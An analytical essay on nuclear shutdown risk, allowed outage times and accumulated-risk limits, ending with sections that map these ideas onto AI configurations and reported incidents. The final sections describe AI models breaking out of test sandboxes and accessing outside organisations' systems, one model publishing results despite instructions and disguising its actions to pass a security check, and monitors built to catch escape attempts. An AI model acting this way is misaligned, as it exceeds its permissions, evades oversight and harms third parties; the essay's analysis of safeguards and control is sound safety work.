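The NRC's *Loss of Vital AC Power and the Residual Heat Removal System* (1990), the report of the team that investigated the Vogtle event, stressed the need to manage risk during shutdown. The NRC then began a wider study. Its staff visited 11 plant sites and reviewed 348 events, most of them from 1988 to mid-1990. Most of the important events involved human error. The NRC traced the weaknesses it found mainly to "the false premise that 'shutdown' means 'safe'".

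Meanwhile, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council, a forerunner of the Nuclear Energy Institute, had written a guideline on planning outages, NUMARC 91-06. It organises the work around five key safety functions:

- decay heat removal, which means carrying heat away from the fuel
- inventory control, which means keeping enough water in the reactor
- power availability
- reactivity control, which means preventing the chain reaction from restarting
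- containment, which during an outage mainly means being able to close it in time

The NRC considers a shut-down plant safe as long as its staff maintain and manage these functions adequately. Planners therefore identify what each function depends on and schedule work so that if one item fails, another is ready. At the invented plant, they might allow an overhaul of diesel A while the reactor is full of water, but not at mid-loop, where diesel B would be the only power supply for the cooling pumps if the grid failed.

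How much backup a function needs depends largely on the time to boiling, which is how long the water would take to boil if cooling stopped. This time is shorter when the fuel gives off more heat, when there is less water, or when the water is already warm. The NRC gives its inspectors different checklists for different times to boiling, water levels and states of the cooling system. It has found that the risk in a pressurised-water reactor rises sharply when crews open the cooling system in a way that stops the steam generators from removing heat, and when the water level reaches mid-loop.

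Backup equipment counts as available only if the staff can put it and its supporting systems into service within half the time available before it is needed. They must also have procedures and training for using it. At Vogtle, the water would have boiled about 95 minutes after cooling stopped. If boiling is the deadline, a backup power source would have had to be ready within about 48 minutes, but the second transformer took 140 minutes.

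Inspectors also check how much of the margin to boiling a plant has used up. They divide the accidental rise in temperature by the rise that would have caused boiling, and a result above 0.2 calls for a quantitative risk assessment. For Vogtle, the result is 46 / 122, or 0.38.

NRC staff thought NUMARC 91-06 covered nearly everything they wanted in an outage programme, except instruments for monitoring the reactor and plans for keeping it cool after a fire.

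### Why plants rely on states more than accumulated probability

At power, a plant can stay in one configuration for days, so analysts can easily multiply the risk rate by the duration. During an outage, the water level, the openings in the cooling system and the equipment in service may all change within a day while decay heat steadily falls, so analysts need a separate model for each state. The result also depends heavily on whether people notice a problem and recover in time, and the probability of that is hard to estimate. Planners can more easily check that two cooling pumps and two power sources are available before operators lower the water level than estimate this probability.

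The NRC has accepted this approach. Its paper on shutdown risk (NRC, 2000) quoted NRC guidance that a qualitative treatment of operating modes missing from a PRA "may be sufficient in many cases". The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, however, repeated in its comments on a 1997 proposal that the staff needed a more quantitative understanding of shutdown risk. According to the NRC's *Meeting of the Joint Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1999), the research budget for this work had shrunk to about $400,000 for the fiscal year, with nothing planned after that.

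Checking each function separately makes it harder to judge the plant as a whole. If power availability and containment are both weaker than usual, for example, a loss of power would threaten the fuel while the last barrier was open. Two separate ratings may not reveal that combination. In a study for EPRI, Morgan (2015) noted gaps in the guidance on judging overall risk when several functions are involved. Plants have refined the method since the early 1990s, and EPRI reports that they typically monitor more than the original five functions.

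A rating of this kind also barely reflects duration. Six days at mid-loop with a given set of equipment would get the same rating as two days, even if the core damage probability was three times as large. An ICDP limit would account for that difference, but applying it requires a credible estimate of the core damage rate.

### Shutdown risk studies and the abandoned rule

Analysts have produced such rates for some plants. Mankamo, Kim and Samanta (1993), in *Technical Specification Action Statements Requiring Shutdown*, report a study of the Zion plant in Illinois, which found that accidents starting during shutdown contributed between one-twentieth and one-fifth as much to yearly core damage risk as accidents starting at power. Because a plant spends much less time shut down than at power, this yearly comparison understates the relative risk of an hour spent shut down. If the plant were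 shut down for 10 per cent of the year, these ratios would imply an average hourly risk during shutdown of between 0.45 and 1.8 times the risk at power.

Risk also varies during an outage. The NRC commissioned studies of Surry, a pressurised-water reactor in Virginia, and Grand Gulf, a boiling-water reactor in Mississippi. In its 1993 review, the NRC reported that every shutdown probabilistic risk assessment for a pressurised-water reactor had found that the main contributor to risk was loss of residual heat removal while the water level was low.

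The NRC first published a proposed rule on shutdown operation in 1994. In *Issuance for Public Comment of Proposed Rulemaking Package*, Callan (1997) told the commissioners that the staff intended to issue a new version for comment. That version would have required plants to maintain and monitor decay heat removal, water inventory and pressure control, and to have equipment ready in case the operating cooling system failed.

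To estimate the benefit, the staff calculated CDF with and without the industry's voluntary measures. The NRC later summarised the results.

| Assumed practice during shutdown | Pressurised-water reactors (per year) | Boiling-water reactors (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the law required | About 1E-2 | About 1E-3 |
| Minimal use of voluntary guidance | 8E-5 | 1E-5 |
| Thorough use of voluntary guidance | 2E-6 | 6E-7 |

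The first row describes a hypothetical plant that gets no credit for anything its owner could change without permission. It still shows how little the legal requirements achieved alone. For pressurised-water reactors, even minimal use of the voluntary guidance lowered the estimate by a factor of more than 100.

The staff concluded that safety during shutdown depended largely on measures that owners could withdraw without NRC approval, which was a reason to have a rule. But they also concluded that the rule would do little for plants that already had effective practices. The commissioners gave more weight to current performance. In a memorandum that the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* dates to 11 December 1997, they did not authorise the rule, and told the staff to keep monitoring shutdown operations. They reserved the right to act if performance worsened.

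Their decision spared plants a rule that might have changed little in practice, but it also left plants free to drop the voluntary measures. The later amendment to the Maintenance Rule, which also covers shutdown, only partly addressed this problem because it doesn't prescribe a minimum set of equipment.

### Continuing at power or shutting down

Suppose diesel A at the invented plant is still disassembled when its 72-hour limit expires. Shutting down ends the risk of running at power with one diesel, but it adds transition risk, the risk of changing from one operating state to another. Operators must reduce power, start idle systems and rely on them to remove decay heat. The NRC notes in Regulatory Guide 1.177 that a loss of the grid or of the normal water supply to the steam generators may be more frequent during this transition than at steady power.

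The guide lets an applicant support a longer allowed outage time by comparing the risk of staying at power during the repair with the risk of shutting down for the same period. The risk of staying at power is calculated in much the same way as an ICCDP. To estimate the risk of shutting down, analysts must model the stages of the shutdown, the events that could interrupt cooling at each stage, and the time available for recovery as decay heat falls. Most applicants have left shutdown risk out or assumed that it would only strengthen their case. The NRC suggests a comparison mainly when the result of the ordinary calculation is close to or above the guidelines and the missing equipment is needed for shutdown.

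For the invented plant, assume that shutting down, completing the repair and restarting would add 5E-7 to the probability of core damage, however long the repair takes. Continuing at power adds 1.53E-7 a day, so the two options would add the same probability if the repair took 3.3 days. The table gives the total added probability for repairs of different lengths.

| Length of repair | Stay at power throughout | Shut down at once | Wait 72 hours, then shut down |
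|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 3.1E-7 | 5.0E-7 | Repair finishes first |
| 4 days | 6.1E-7 | 5.0E-7 | 9.6E-7 |
| 10 days | 1.5E-6 | 5.0E-7 | 9.6E-7 |

For the 4-day repair, waiting and then shutting down is the worst choice, because the plant takes on both the risk of staying at power and the risk of shutting down. Mankamo and colleagues therefore advise operators to shut down as soon as possible if the repair will clearly be long. When the repair time is unknown, as it often is, a limit close to the break-even time is a reasonable compromise. If the plant waits 3.3 days and then shuts down, the total added risk is 1.0E-6, twice that of an immediate shutdown. If the repair finishes earlier, staying at power was the better choice.

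The break-even time depends on what has failed, since some equipment matters more during shutdown than at power. Mankamo and colleagues compared the alternatives for two decay heat removal systems at Grand Gulf. They adapted a method that analysts in Finland had used to reconsider the time limits at the TVO plant.

| Failed equipment | CDF if the plant stays at power | Shutting down compared with staying at power for an average repair |
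|---|---|---|
| One residual heat removal train | Slightly higher | Slightly riskier |
| Two residual heat removal trains | Slightly higher | About 7 times riskier, though both risks are small |
| One service water train | About 7 times baseline | Safer if the repair takes more than about 3 days |
| Two service water trains | About 160 times baseline | About twice as risky |
| All three service water trains | Nearly 10,000 times baseline | About 3 times riskier |

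The service water system carries heat away from the residual heat removal system and supports other safety equipment. When two of its three trains were out, the technical specifications required an immediate shutdown, which by this calculation doubled the risk. A plant that shuts down has to remove decay heat straight away. If it stays at power instead, it will probably not need the missing equipment before the repair is finished, because an upset that forces a shutdown typically has less than a 1 per cent chance of happening during an average repair.

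These results come from one plant and seem to favour longer limits for worse failures. Mankamo and colleagues warn against setting limits purely on such a comparison, because staff who could not finish one repair in time would have an incentive to declare a second failure and gain a longer limit. They suggest allowing two days after the loss of two or three service water trains, but only if staff judge by the end of the first day that they can restore one train by the end of the second. Otherwise the shutdown should begin immediately.

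The NRC adds in Regulatory Guide 1.177 that the two estimates may not be equally uncertain, and that a large risk in one alternative does not by itself justify the other. If every option is too risky, the applicant should look for ways to reduce the risk, not only ask for more time. For example, if shutting down the invented plant added 5E-6 instead of 5E-7, the comparison would seem to justify running for 33 days with one diesel. The owner should first find out why shutting down is so dangerous, and whether a temporary generator or another source of cooling water would reduce the risk.

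## What the limits leave unbounded

A plant can decide how to handle one equipment outage by comparing the risk of making the repair at power with the risk of shutting down. But it has many such outages a year, and most of its limits start again from zero each time. The limits also rely on a risk model that omits some accidents and misestimates the risk of others.

### Repeated outages

In Regulatory Guide 1.177, the NRC tells applicants that the ICCDPs of separate outages do not generally accumulate. Each one gives the added risk of a single event if that event happens, and outages at different times are different events. Yearly risks do accumulate. For one item of equipment,

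yearly outage risk = outages per year × added CDF while the item is out × average duration in years.

Suppose the invented plant took one of its two diesels out for planned work ten times a year, for 6.5 days each time. Each outage would add 1E-6, the limit for a single use, but together they would add 1E-5. Average CDF would rise from 2.0E-5 to 3.0E-5 a year, and the plant would spend 65 days of the year with only one diesel.

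A careful licence application would reveal this, because a permanent change must also meet the guidelines on annual CDF. But the applicant has to forecast how often staff will use the new limit, and technical specifications do not usually restrict how often they do so afterwards. According to the guide, staff may take a component out of service 3 to 10 times as often as it fails. An applicant who counted one 6.5-day repair a year and forgot planned maintenance could report a yearly risk of 1E-6 when the true figure was up to 1E-5.

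The Maintenance Rule offers some protection once the new limit is in use. If equipment falls short of its performance criteria, the NRC expects the owner to check whether an earlier licence change contributed. The owner may then have to consider asking for a shorter limit. This check would catch the 65 days only if the plant's criteria covered time out of service as well as failures.

### The periodic check on extensions

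According to the NRC's template, plants with calculated time limits (RICTs) must also periodically add up the risk of running beyond their ordinary limits, as NEI 06-09 requires. The total must increase CDF by less than 1E-5 a year and LERF by less than 1E-6 a year.

A calculated limit lets one outage add up to 1E-5 to the probability of core damage, which would raise that year's average CDF by 1E-5. An outage that lasts the full limit can therefore use nearly all of the year's allowance, but not quite all, because the check excludes time within the ordinary limit. After an unexplained diesel failure, for example, the invented plant has a calculated limit of 18 days. The first 72 hours add 1.7E-6, which is excluded, and the rest adds 8.3E-6, or 83 per cent of the allowance. A second such outage in the same year would take the plant well over the allowance.

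Planned overhauls add less risk. In a 30-day diesel outage, the 27 days beyond the ordinary limit add 4.1E-6, so the plant could have at most two such outages a year.

The plant calculates this total from risk it has already incurred. The standard licence wording does not require operators to end an extension when risk reaches a set yearly total, so a plant could exceed the allowance and discover it only at the next check.

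The check uses the values that Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets for lasting changes to a plant. George Apostolakis questioned this comparison when the NRC's advisers reviewed the method in 2007. The arithmetic is sound because both quantities are increases in average yearly CDF. But a lasting change of 1E-5 a year spreads the added risk evenly over the year, whereas an outage of a diesel and the backup pump can add as much in six days by raising CDF to 31 times its baseline.

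### Whether the limits are budgets

Few of the nuclear limits work like a budget, which sets a total for a period so that each use leaves less for the rest of it.

| Limit | What counts towards it | When the count restarts | Is it a budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCDP limit for an allowed outage time | One outage of the maximum length | With every outage | No, it caps each use |
| Guideline on annual CDF | The applicant's forecast of a typical year | The forecast is not a running count | No, actual outages do not count against it |
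| ICDP bands for maintenance | Planned or actual configurations | When the plant's own procedure says so | Partly |
| Calculated limit of 1E-5 | All added risk since the equipment went out of service | When the equipment returns | Yes, but for one outage only |
| Periodic check on extensions | Time beyond the ordinary limits | Each year | Nearly, but the plant adds it up afterwards |
| Ceiling of 1E-3 a year on CDF | Only the current rate | There is no running count | No |

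How strict a limit on accumulated risk is depends on when the running total restarts. Weglian (2026), in *Configuration Risk Management*, an EPRI tutorial, compares accumulated-risk measures to tanks that fill over time. A plant needs a rule for when to empty the tank, such as every week, to match its work schedule, or whenever CDF falls close enough to baseline.

Suppose the invented plant resets its running total of added risk to zero every Monday morning. A 12-day diesel outage that begins on a Tuesday adds 9.2E-7 in each of two weeks, so the total never reaches the 1E-6 at which the staff would have to act. Without the reset, it would reach 1.8E-6. A plant that waited for CDF to return to baseline before resetting would avoid this error, but it could still reset the total between two outages a day apart.

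Weglian reports that most US utilities are moving from thresholds on momentary risk to measures of accumulated risk. A plant might set the momentary thresholds at 2, 10 and 20 times its baseline CDF. With a diesel and the backup pump both out of service, the invented plant would pass the highest threshold immediately. On an accumulated measure, it would take 15 hours to reach the first band and about six days to reach the top one. Weglian calls the momentary thresholds typically much more conservative. But if an owner makes the plant safer, its baseline falls and the same added risk becomes a larger multiple of it, so the plant perversely reaches its thresholds more easily.

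### Accidents the model omits or misjudges

All of these totals assume that the PRA is right. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), a guide for the NRC, distinguishes parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about an input, such as the probability that a diesel generator fails. Model uncertainty is doubt about how to represent something, such as how long a pump can run without cooling. Completeness uncertainty comes from whatever the analysts left out, knowingly or not.

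Omitting a hazard from the risk model can matter much more during an outage than it does for the plant's overall risk. Suppose an unmodelled flood would cut off the grid and disable the backup pump at the invented plant once in 1,000 years. With both diesels in service, the flood adds 1E-3 × 0.0014, or 1.4E-6 a year, which is 7 per cent of baseline CDF. With diesel A out, it adds 1E-3 × 0.02, or 2.0E-5 a year. The true increase from the outage is then 7.4E-5 a year instead of 5.58E-5, and the accumulated increase reaches 1E-6 in 4.9 days instead of 6.5.

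Maintenance can also start an accident, for example if a mechanic opens the wrong breaker or leaves a valve in the wrong position. According to the NRC's guide, PRAs do not typically separate upsets caused by tests and maintenance from other upsets. The model then spreads these upsets over the whole year, although they happen during the work. Under the guide, applicants should also consider new human errors when they move maintenance from shutdown to power operation, since different people and activities may be involved.

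Analysts may use a bounding estimate for fires, earthquakes and other hazards they have not modelled in detail. This is a figure they expect to be at least as high as the true risk. In 2007 NRC staff told their advisers that they might accept a bounding estimate for fire, although the later template requires a fire PRA.

An assumption that safely overestimates total risk may underestimate how much an outage increases it. For example, the South Texas earthquake model assumed that similar equipment would all fail together. Suppose the invented plant's owner made the same assumption about an earthquake that cuts off the grid once in 1,000 years and disables a diesel with probability 0.3. If the backup pump still fails one time in ten, the results would be as follows.

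| Assumption about the two diesels | CDF from earthquakes, both in service | CDF from earthquakes, one out | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always fail together | 3.0E-5 | 3.0E-5 | None |
| They fail independently | 9.0E-6 | 3.0E-5 | 2.1E-5 |

If a model assumes that the diesels always fail together in an earthquake, the second one would provide no extra protection, so taking it out of service appears to add no risk. This assumption overstates the plant's total risk but hides the risk added by the outage. An owner who uses a fixed allowance for earthquake risk must therefore add it to the calculated increase in risk. If the same allowance is included in the runs with and without the outage, it cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other.

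Discarding minor accident sequences can lead analysts to underestimate risk even when only one item is out of service. The NRC wants analysts to keep any sequence that a licence change directly affects, even if its frequency is below the cutoff. If every cut set containing a component is within a factor of ten of the cutoff, analysts may need to lower the cutoff. Otherwise the component might not appear in the list of cut sets, and its outage would seem to add no risk.

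No adjustment of this kind can deal with failures that nobody has imagined. The NRC relies on defence in depth for those. Drouin and colleagues also recommend monitoring, feedback and corrective action. Monitoring can reveal a diesel generator that often stops unexpectedly, but it is unlikely to reveal a scenario that would damage the core once in 10,000 years before the accident happens.

### The argument from shared causes

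The NRC argues in Regulatory Guide 1.177 that such errors matter less for outage times than for most other decisions. Earlier sensitivity analyses found that uncertainty affected the risk from changing outage times less than the risk from changing a plant's design or significantly changing its operating procedures. The NRC explains that the same causes of failure are present before and after the change, so an error in the model tends to affect both cases similarly. A relatively minor extension is unlikely to introduce new upsets or new ways for equipment to fail. It changes only how long the plant is exposed to a familiar risk, and analysts can predict the effect from operating experience.

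Under the guide, however, applicants must justify any departure from this pattern. The effects of several simultaneous outages may also become significant if the extension is relatively large. In that case the NRC relies on the plant's restrictions on risky combinations and its programme for assessing configurations, which the applicant must show to be robust.

The argument is clearly right that doubling the length of every diesel outage doubles the yearly risk from those outages, whatever the true frequency of accidents. But the NRC's limits are absolute amounts of risk, so the size of the increase matters as well as its proportion. The table shows what happens at the invented plant if various frequencies are three times the analysts' estimates.

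| What is three times as frequent | Baseline CDF | CDF with one diesel out | Ratio | Increase | Time to add 1E-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the model is right) | 2.0E-5 | 7.6E-5 | 3.8 | 5.6E-5 | 6.5 days |
| All accidents | 6.0E-5 | 2.3E-4 | 3.8 | 1.7E-4 | 2.2 days |
| Only accidents unrelated to the diesels | 5.2E-5 | 1.1E-4 | 2.1 | 5.6E-5 | 6.5 days |
| Loss of the grid, all year | 2.8E-5 | 2.0E-4 | 6.9 | 1.7E-4 | 2.2 days |
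| Loss of the grid, only during the diesel work | 2.0E-5 | 2.0E-4 | 9.8 | 1.8E-4 | 2.1 days |

If every accident frequency is wrong by the same factor, the difference between the two CDFs is wrong by that factor too, but their ratio is unaffected. The ICCDP is based on the difference, so if the true frequencies were three times the estimates, a 6.5-day outage calculated to add 1E-6 would add 3E-6. Thresholds set as multiples of baseline CDF would avoid this error, but they would be affected by errors in the frequency of accidents unrelated to the outage, which change the ratio and not the difference.

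The argument fails when the error concerns accidents that the missing equipment protects against, as with loss of the grid in the fourth row. In its template for calculated limits, the NRC expects owners to identify the important uncertainties and choose actions to manage the risk from them where necessary. The argument also fails when the work itself creates a hazard, as in the last row. The baseline doesn't include that hazard, so none of the error cancels.

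It is also weaker for calculated limits than for the changes it was first meant to cover. Extending a limit from 72 hours to 30 days makes it ten times as long, which is not a minor change. A longer outage gives more time for other equipment to fail, the weather to worsen, or staff to start other work. The plant has to recalculate when its configuration changes, but the recalculation uses the same model and repeats any error in it.

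New data can also distort comparisons. The NRC warns applicants who update their failure data to use the same data for the case before the change. Suppose the invented plant's owner wants an extension that would add 1.4E-6 a year, and recent experience lowers the estimate for unrelated accidents by 2E-6 a year. If the owner used the new estimate only for the case with the extension, longer outages would appear to make the plant safer.

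### Evidence on accumulated maintenance risk

Little direct evidence shows whether accumulated maintenance risk rose or fell under these programmes. Weglian credits the combination of the Maintenance Rule and maintenance at power with a "profound effect" on the US industry. Utilities concentrated on systems that performed poorly, and their equipment improved. Unplanned outages became less common, refuelling took less time, and plants produced a larger share of their maximum output. He gives no figures for accumulated core damage probability.

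These improvements could accompany either a rise or a fall in risk. Suppose the invented plant's owner moves a 14-day diesel overhaul from the refuelling outage to power operation. Better maintenance also lowers each diesel's failure probability from 0.02 to 0.015, while shared failures stay at 0.001. CDF with everything in service falls by about 0.5E-6 a year, but the overhaul now adds 1.6E-6 at power, so risk at power rises by 1.1E-6 a year. But both diesels are now available during refuelling, when losing one might matter more. Without a model of shutdown risk, the owner cannot tell whether total risk rose or fell.

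The NRC acknowledges a similar gap in its guide. People usually argue that a small calculated increase is offset by benefits that the PRA does not model, such as better maintenance. When an applicant first asks for a longer limit, nobody has data on how the equipment performs under it, so the NRC tells analysts to assume that failures are as frequent as before. This assumption may slightly overstate the yearly risk. It also leaves the expected benefit out of the calculation, so somebody would have to look for it afterwards.

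The clearest figures are on shutdowns. Kee and Johnson (2016), in *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications*, searched the NRC's event reports for production losses caused by technical specifications. They list nine required shutdowns between 2006 and 2015, and calculated limits could have prevented only two of them. The other seven involved leaks from the reactor's cooling system, which the programme does not cover. So few avoidable shutdowns suggest that the programme did little in that period to spare plants the risk of shutting down. The figures do not show how much risk plants added by using longer limits for planned work, but plants in the programme have to record this added risk, so their owners have the data.

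### Objections from outside the NRC

In 2011, the philosophers Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson warned that people who use PRA may concentrate on the dangers they can quantify and neglect the rest, and that security threats make this worse. At the invented plant, for example, no failure rate describes a saboteur who waits until a diesel is out of service. Kee and Johnson, who have worked on PRA in the industry, largely agree with the warning.

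The NRC therefore requires defence in depth and safety margins as well as a low risk estimate. Doorn and Hansson still consider PRA indispensable for setting priorities, including in maintenance. For example, a PRA can show that one week is better than another for working on the backup pump, even if the risk estimates for both weeks are too low. Deciding that an outage is acceptable because it adds less than 1E-6 depends much more on the absolute figure.

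Kee and Johnson also argue that owners have little reason to develop a PRA beyond the legal minimum unless it saves them money elsewhere. They estimate that maintaining a PRA costs about $1 million a year for a site with two reactors, and introducing a fire PRA can cost more than $6 million. The industry consensus is that the resulting fire risk estimates are far too high. Calculated limits give owners a reason to improve their PRAs, since a plant can use the limits only for equipment that its PRA adequately models. But the two avoidable shutdowns in a decade suggest that this reason may not be strong.

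Before the NRC adds or changes a requirement, it formally analyzes the change and quantifies its costs and benefits. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*, a critique on the website of the citizens' group EFMR, claims that the NRC does no such analysis before it accepts a plant's failure to meet an existing requirement, except when it issues a notice of enforcement discretion. The NRC can issue this notice when a reactor is about to violate its technical specifications. Weglian describes this as a one-time request to stay at power past a time limit, supported by a detailed risk assessment of every configuration planned for the period.

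The critique also cites a case in which analysis revealed a risk that led the NRC to refuse Duke Energy's request for two more years to comply with a fire protection standard.

The NRC's standard licence wording partly addresses this objection for plants with calculated limits. It requires a PRA of the plant as its owner built, operates and maintains it, so a known defect should affect the calculation. If a tolerated fault made the invented plant's backup pump fail one time in five instead of one in ten, the added risk of a diesel outage would double, and the calculated limit after an unexplained diesel failure would fall from 18 days to 9. A plant with only fixed limits would still have a 72-hour limit, whatever other faults the NRC had allowed it to leave unrepaired.

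## Which AI changes are temporary risk increases

An allowed outage time depends on staff knowing what is out of service and being able to restore it. AI developers change their systems constantly, but many of the changes are permanent, and a developer may not know that a safeguard has stopped working. To use the nuclear limits, a developer would need to define the equivalent of a plant's configuration and decide which changes to it are temporary.

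### What makes up an AI configuration

An AI configuration has four parts:

- the model version, including any later training
- its tools and permissions, such as access to the internet or to a company's code
- its users, who may be a few employees or the general public
- the safeguards and monitoring in force, such as a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) or a classifier (a program that detects and blocks prohibited activity)

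The risk from a model can change even if the model does not. When OpenAI moves a model from research into internal use, employees can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that this raises the risk, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, which reveals little about how models are used inside a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research institute GovAI, recommends giving evaluators employee-like access so that they can examine a developer's monitoring and permissions as well as its models.

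Approval should therefore cover the whole configuration, not just the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". If the developer later gives the model a new tool, that argument may no longer hold.

### Missing safeguards, updates and capability jumps

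Three kinds of change can raise the risk, and they differ in what would bring it back to its earlier level.

| Change | Nuclear counterpart | What would bring the risk back down | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard is off for a test or replacement | A diesel is out of service for testing or repair | Restoring the safeguard | The test may prompt the model to do exactly what the safeguard prevents |
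| The developer updates the model or adds a tool | A permanent licence change, with little operating experience at first | Withdrawing the update or tool | The end of a trial period often brings wider use, and so more risk |
| The model's capability jumps | The grid becomes permanently less reliable | Withdrawing the model or strengthening the safeguards to match | A more capable model may also defeat several safeguards at once |

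Developers sometimes switch safeguards off on purpose. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company tests its Claude models' hacking ability without the safeguards of the released versions, to measure what the underlying model can do. This is much like taking diesel A out of service, because the work has a start and an end, and the added risk disappears when the safeguard returns.

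A diesel generator outage does not normally make the grid more likely to fail, but a hacking test can make harm more likely because it instructs the model to attack something. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that such tests favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. Calendar time is a poor measure of this exposure, since a weekend with 10,000 runs gives a model more opportunities to do harm than a month with 100.

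Developers can also design a safeguard so that nothing runs without it. OpenAI's central Control Room system can stop a research model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks all requests to the models until it recovers, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language report from November 2026. In nuclear terms, Control Room has an allowed outage time of zero. At the time of the report, OpenAI had applied this arrangement to research on its most advanced models and was extending it to the rest.

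A model update or a new tool is different because the developer intends to keep it. The NRC would treat such a change at a plant as permanent and judge it by the increase in yearly risk. Only the uncertainty about how the new version behaves in real use is temporary. Suppose a developer gives a coding model access to the live internet but lets only 50 employees use it for the first 30 days. If they find no problems, the developer can be more confident that the risk is low, but an hour of use is as risky on day 31 as on day 1. If 50,000 people then get access, the total risk probably rises, and a limit that counted only the first 30 days would miss most of the exposure.

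A capability jump changes the hazard that the safeguards have to contain. OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their sandbox. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a newer model that kept trying and, after an hour, found a way out, although the sandbox was no weaker than before.

The equivalent at the invented plant would be a lasting decline in the regional grid's reliability. If the grid always failed ten times as often, and not just during a storm, baseline CDF would rise from 2.0E-5 to 5.8E-5 a year. Waiting would not restore the old baseline, and every later diesel outage would add ten times as much risk as before. This comparison still understates the AI risk, because an unreliable grid does not make the diesels easier to disable. A more capable model might get past the sandbox, the classifier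 and the monitor, so its capability would be a common cause of their failure.

Keeping a model inside the company does not remove this hazard. Anthropic acknowledged this to Axios, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. The article adds that unreleased models at both companies are reportedly far more capable than the public ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. On that argument, a delay helps only if developers improve their safeguards in the meantime.

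One release can involve all three changes. A new version is an update, it may be much more capable, and the developer may test it with safeguards off.

### Anthropic's evaluations with unexpected internet access

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The usual classifiers and monitoring were off, as Anthropic intended. But the test environment, provided by the outside evaluation company Irregular, was connected to the internet, and neither company knew. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

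Either condition alone would probably have been harmless. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, and it considers tests without them safe if the environment is properly sealed. The combination resembles having the diesel and the backup pump out of service together when nobody knows the pump is out, so a list of the protections that were supposed to be in service would have been wrong.

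Anthropic dated the earliest of these incidents to April. It began reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. In September it reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first review had missed, so the problem had existed on and off for about six months rather than three. Only six of the 141,006 runs in the first review were harmful, but one incident affected 15 outside systems within about an hour. None of the three organisations in the first disclosure had noticed the intrusion.

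Anthropic deliberately switched the safeguards off and later stopped the tests, but the environment's connection to the internet was unintended. The company attributes the connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. It mentions no preset limit on how long or how many times the tests could run without safeguards. A time limit might have reduced the number of incidents, but it would not have revealed the open connection. Requiring staff to check the isolation before each series of runs could have revealed it.

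By 31 August Anthropic had resumed its internal hacking tests and tests by outside partners, both with more layers of protection than before. For the internal tests, it added a classifier that detects and blocks escape attempts as they happen, and it moved the high-risk tests to stronger isolation. It asked partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model what is out of bounds and monitor each run. The models still run with reduced safeguards in these tests, because the purpose is to measure them that way.

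Whether the added risk ended there depends on what caused the incidents. In July Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. A month later it also blamed the models' tendency to reason their way to convenient conclusions about whether their targets were real, and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Sealing the environment fixes the operational failure, but these tendencies remain wherever the same model version is in use. In a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that intentionally included internet access, so there was no faulty connection to repair.

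### OpenAI's pause of a long-horizon model

OpenAI's new model was both an update and a capability jump. The company had built it to work unattended for very long periods, and a limited group of employees began using it under monitoring. In one case it published results outside the company despite an instruction to post them only internally. In another it disguised its actions to get past a security check. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed such behaviour, and many of its safeguards checked one action at a time, so they could allow a series of steps that nobody would have approved as a whole.

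OpenAI paused internal use of the model but does not say who decided this or how long the pause lasted. Limited access had been back for several weeks by 20 July. Before restoring it, the company wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user can then let the work continue if the alarm was false.

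When diesel A returns to service at the invented plant, CDF falls back to 2.0E-5 a year because the plant is the same as before. OpenAI instead kept the more capable model and added new safeguards. The risk could then be higher or lower than it was before that model, and only testing could show which.

The company's evidence for restoring access is encouraging but limited. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company judged all the missed actions to be low in severity. One was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, but it timed out. The results are also harder to interpret because the model did not necessarily repeat its original misbehaviour in a replay.

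OpenAI reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access. A day later it disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The first statement was about one model used internally, so the two do not necessarily conflict, but they show why approval of one configuration is little evidence about another.

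OpenAI does not mention setting any limit in advance on the trial or the pause, such as a maximum number of incidents or a date for deciding whether to withdraw the model. It restored access when it judged the new system good enough.

### Pauses in training

A pause is more like shutting the reactor down, and is not itself a risk increase. The period of added risk comes before it. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards, for its unreleased models. During the pause, which lasted several weeks, the company built a monitoring classifier designed not to teach the model to evade monitoring.

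Most of this training had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic was keeping some environments out of use until staff could review them by hand, and others until an updated classifier was ready. Requiring these steps is stricter than resuming after a fixed time. However, the company mentions no limit set before the pause on how long training could continue with inadequate monitoring, and it describes the decision only as its own.

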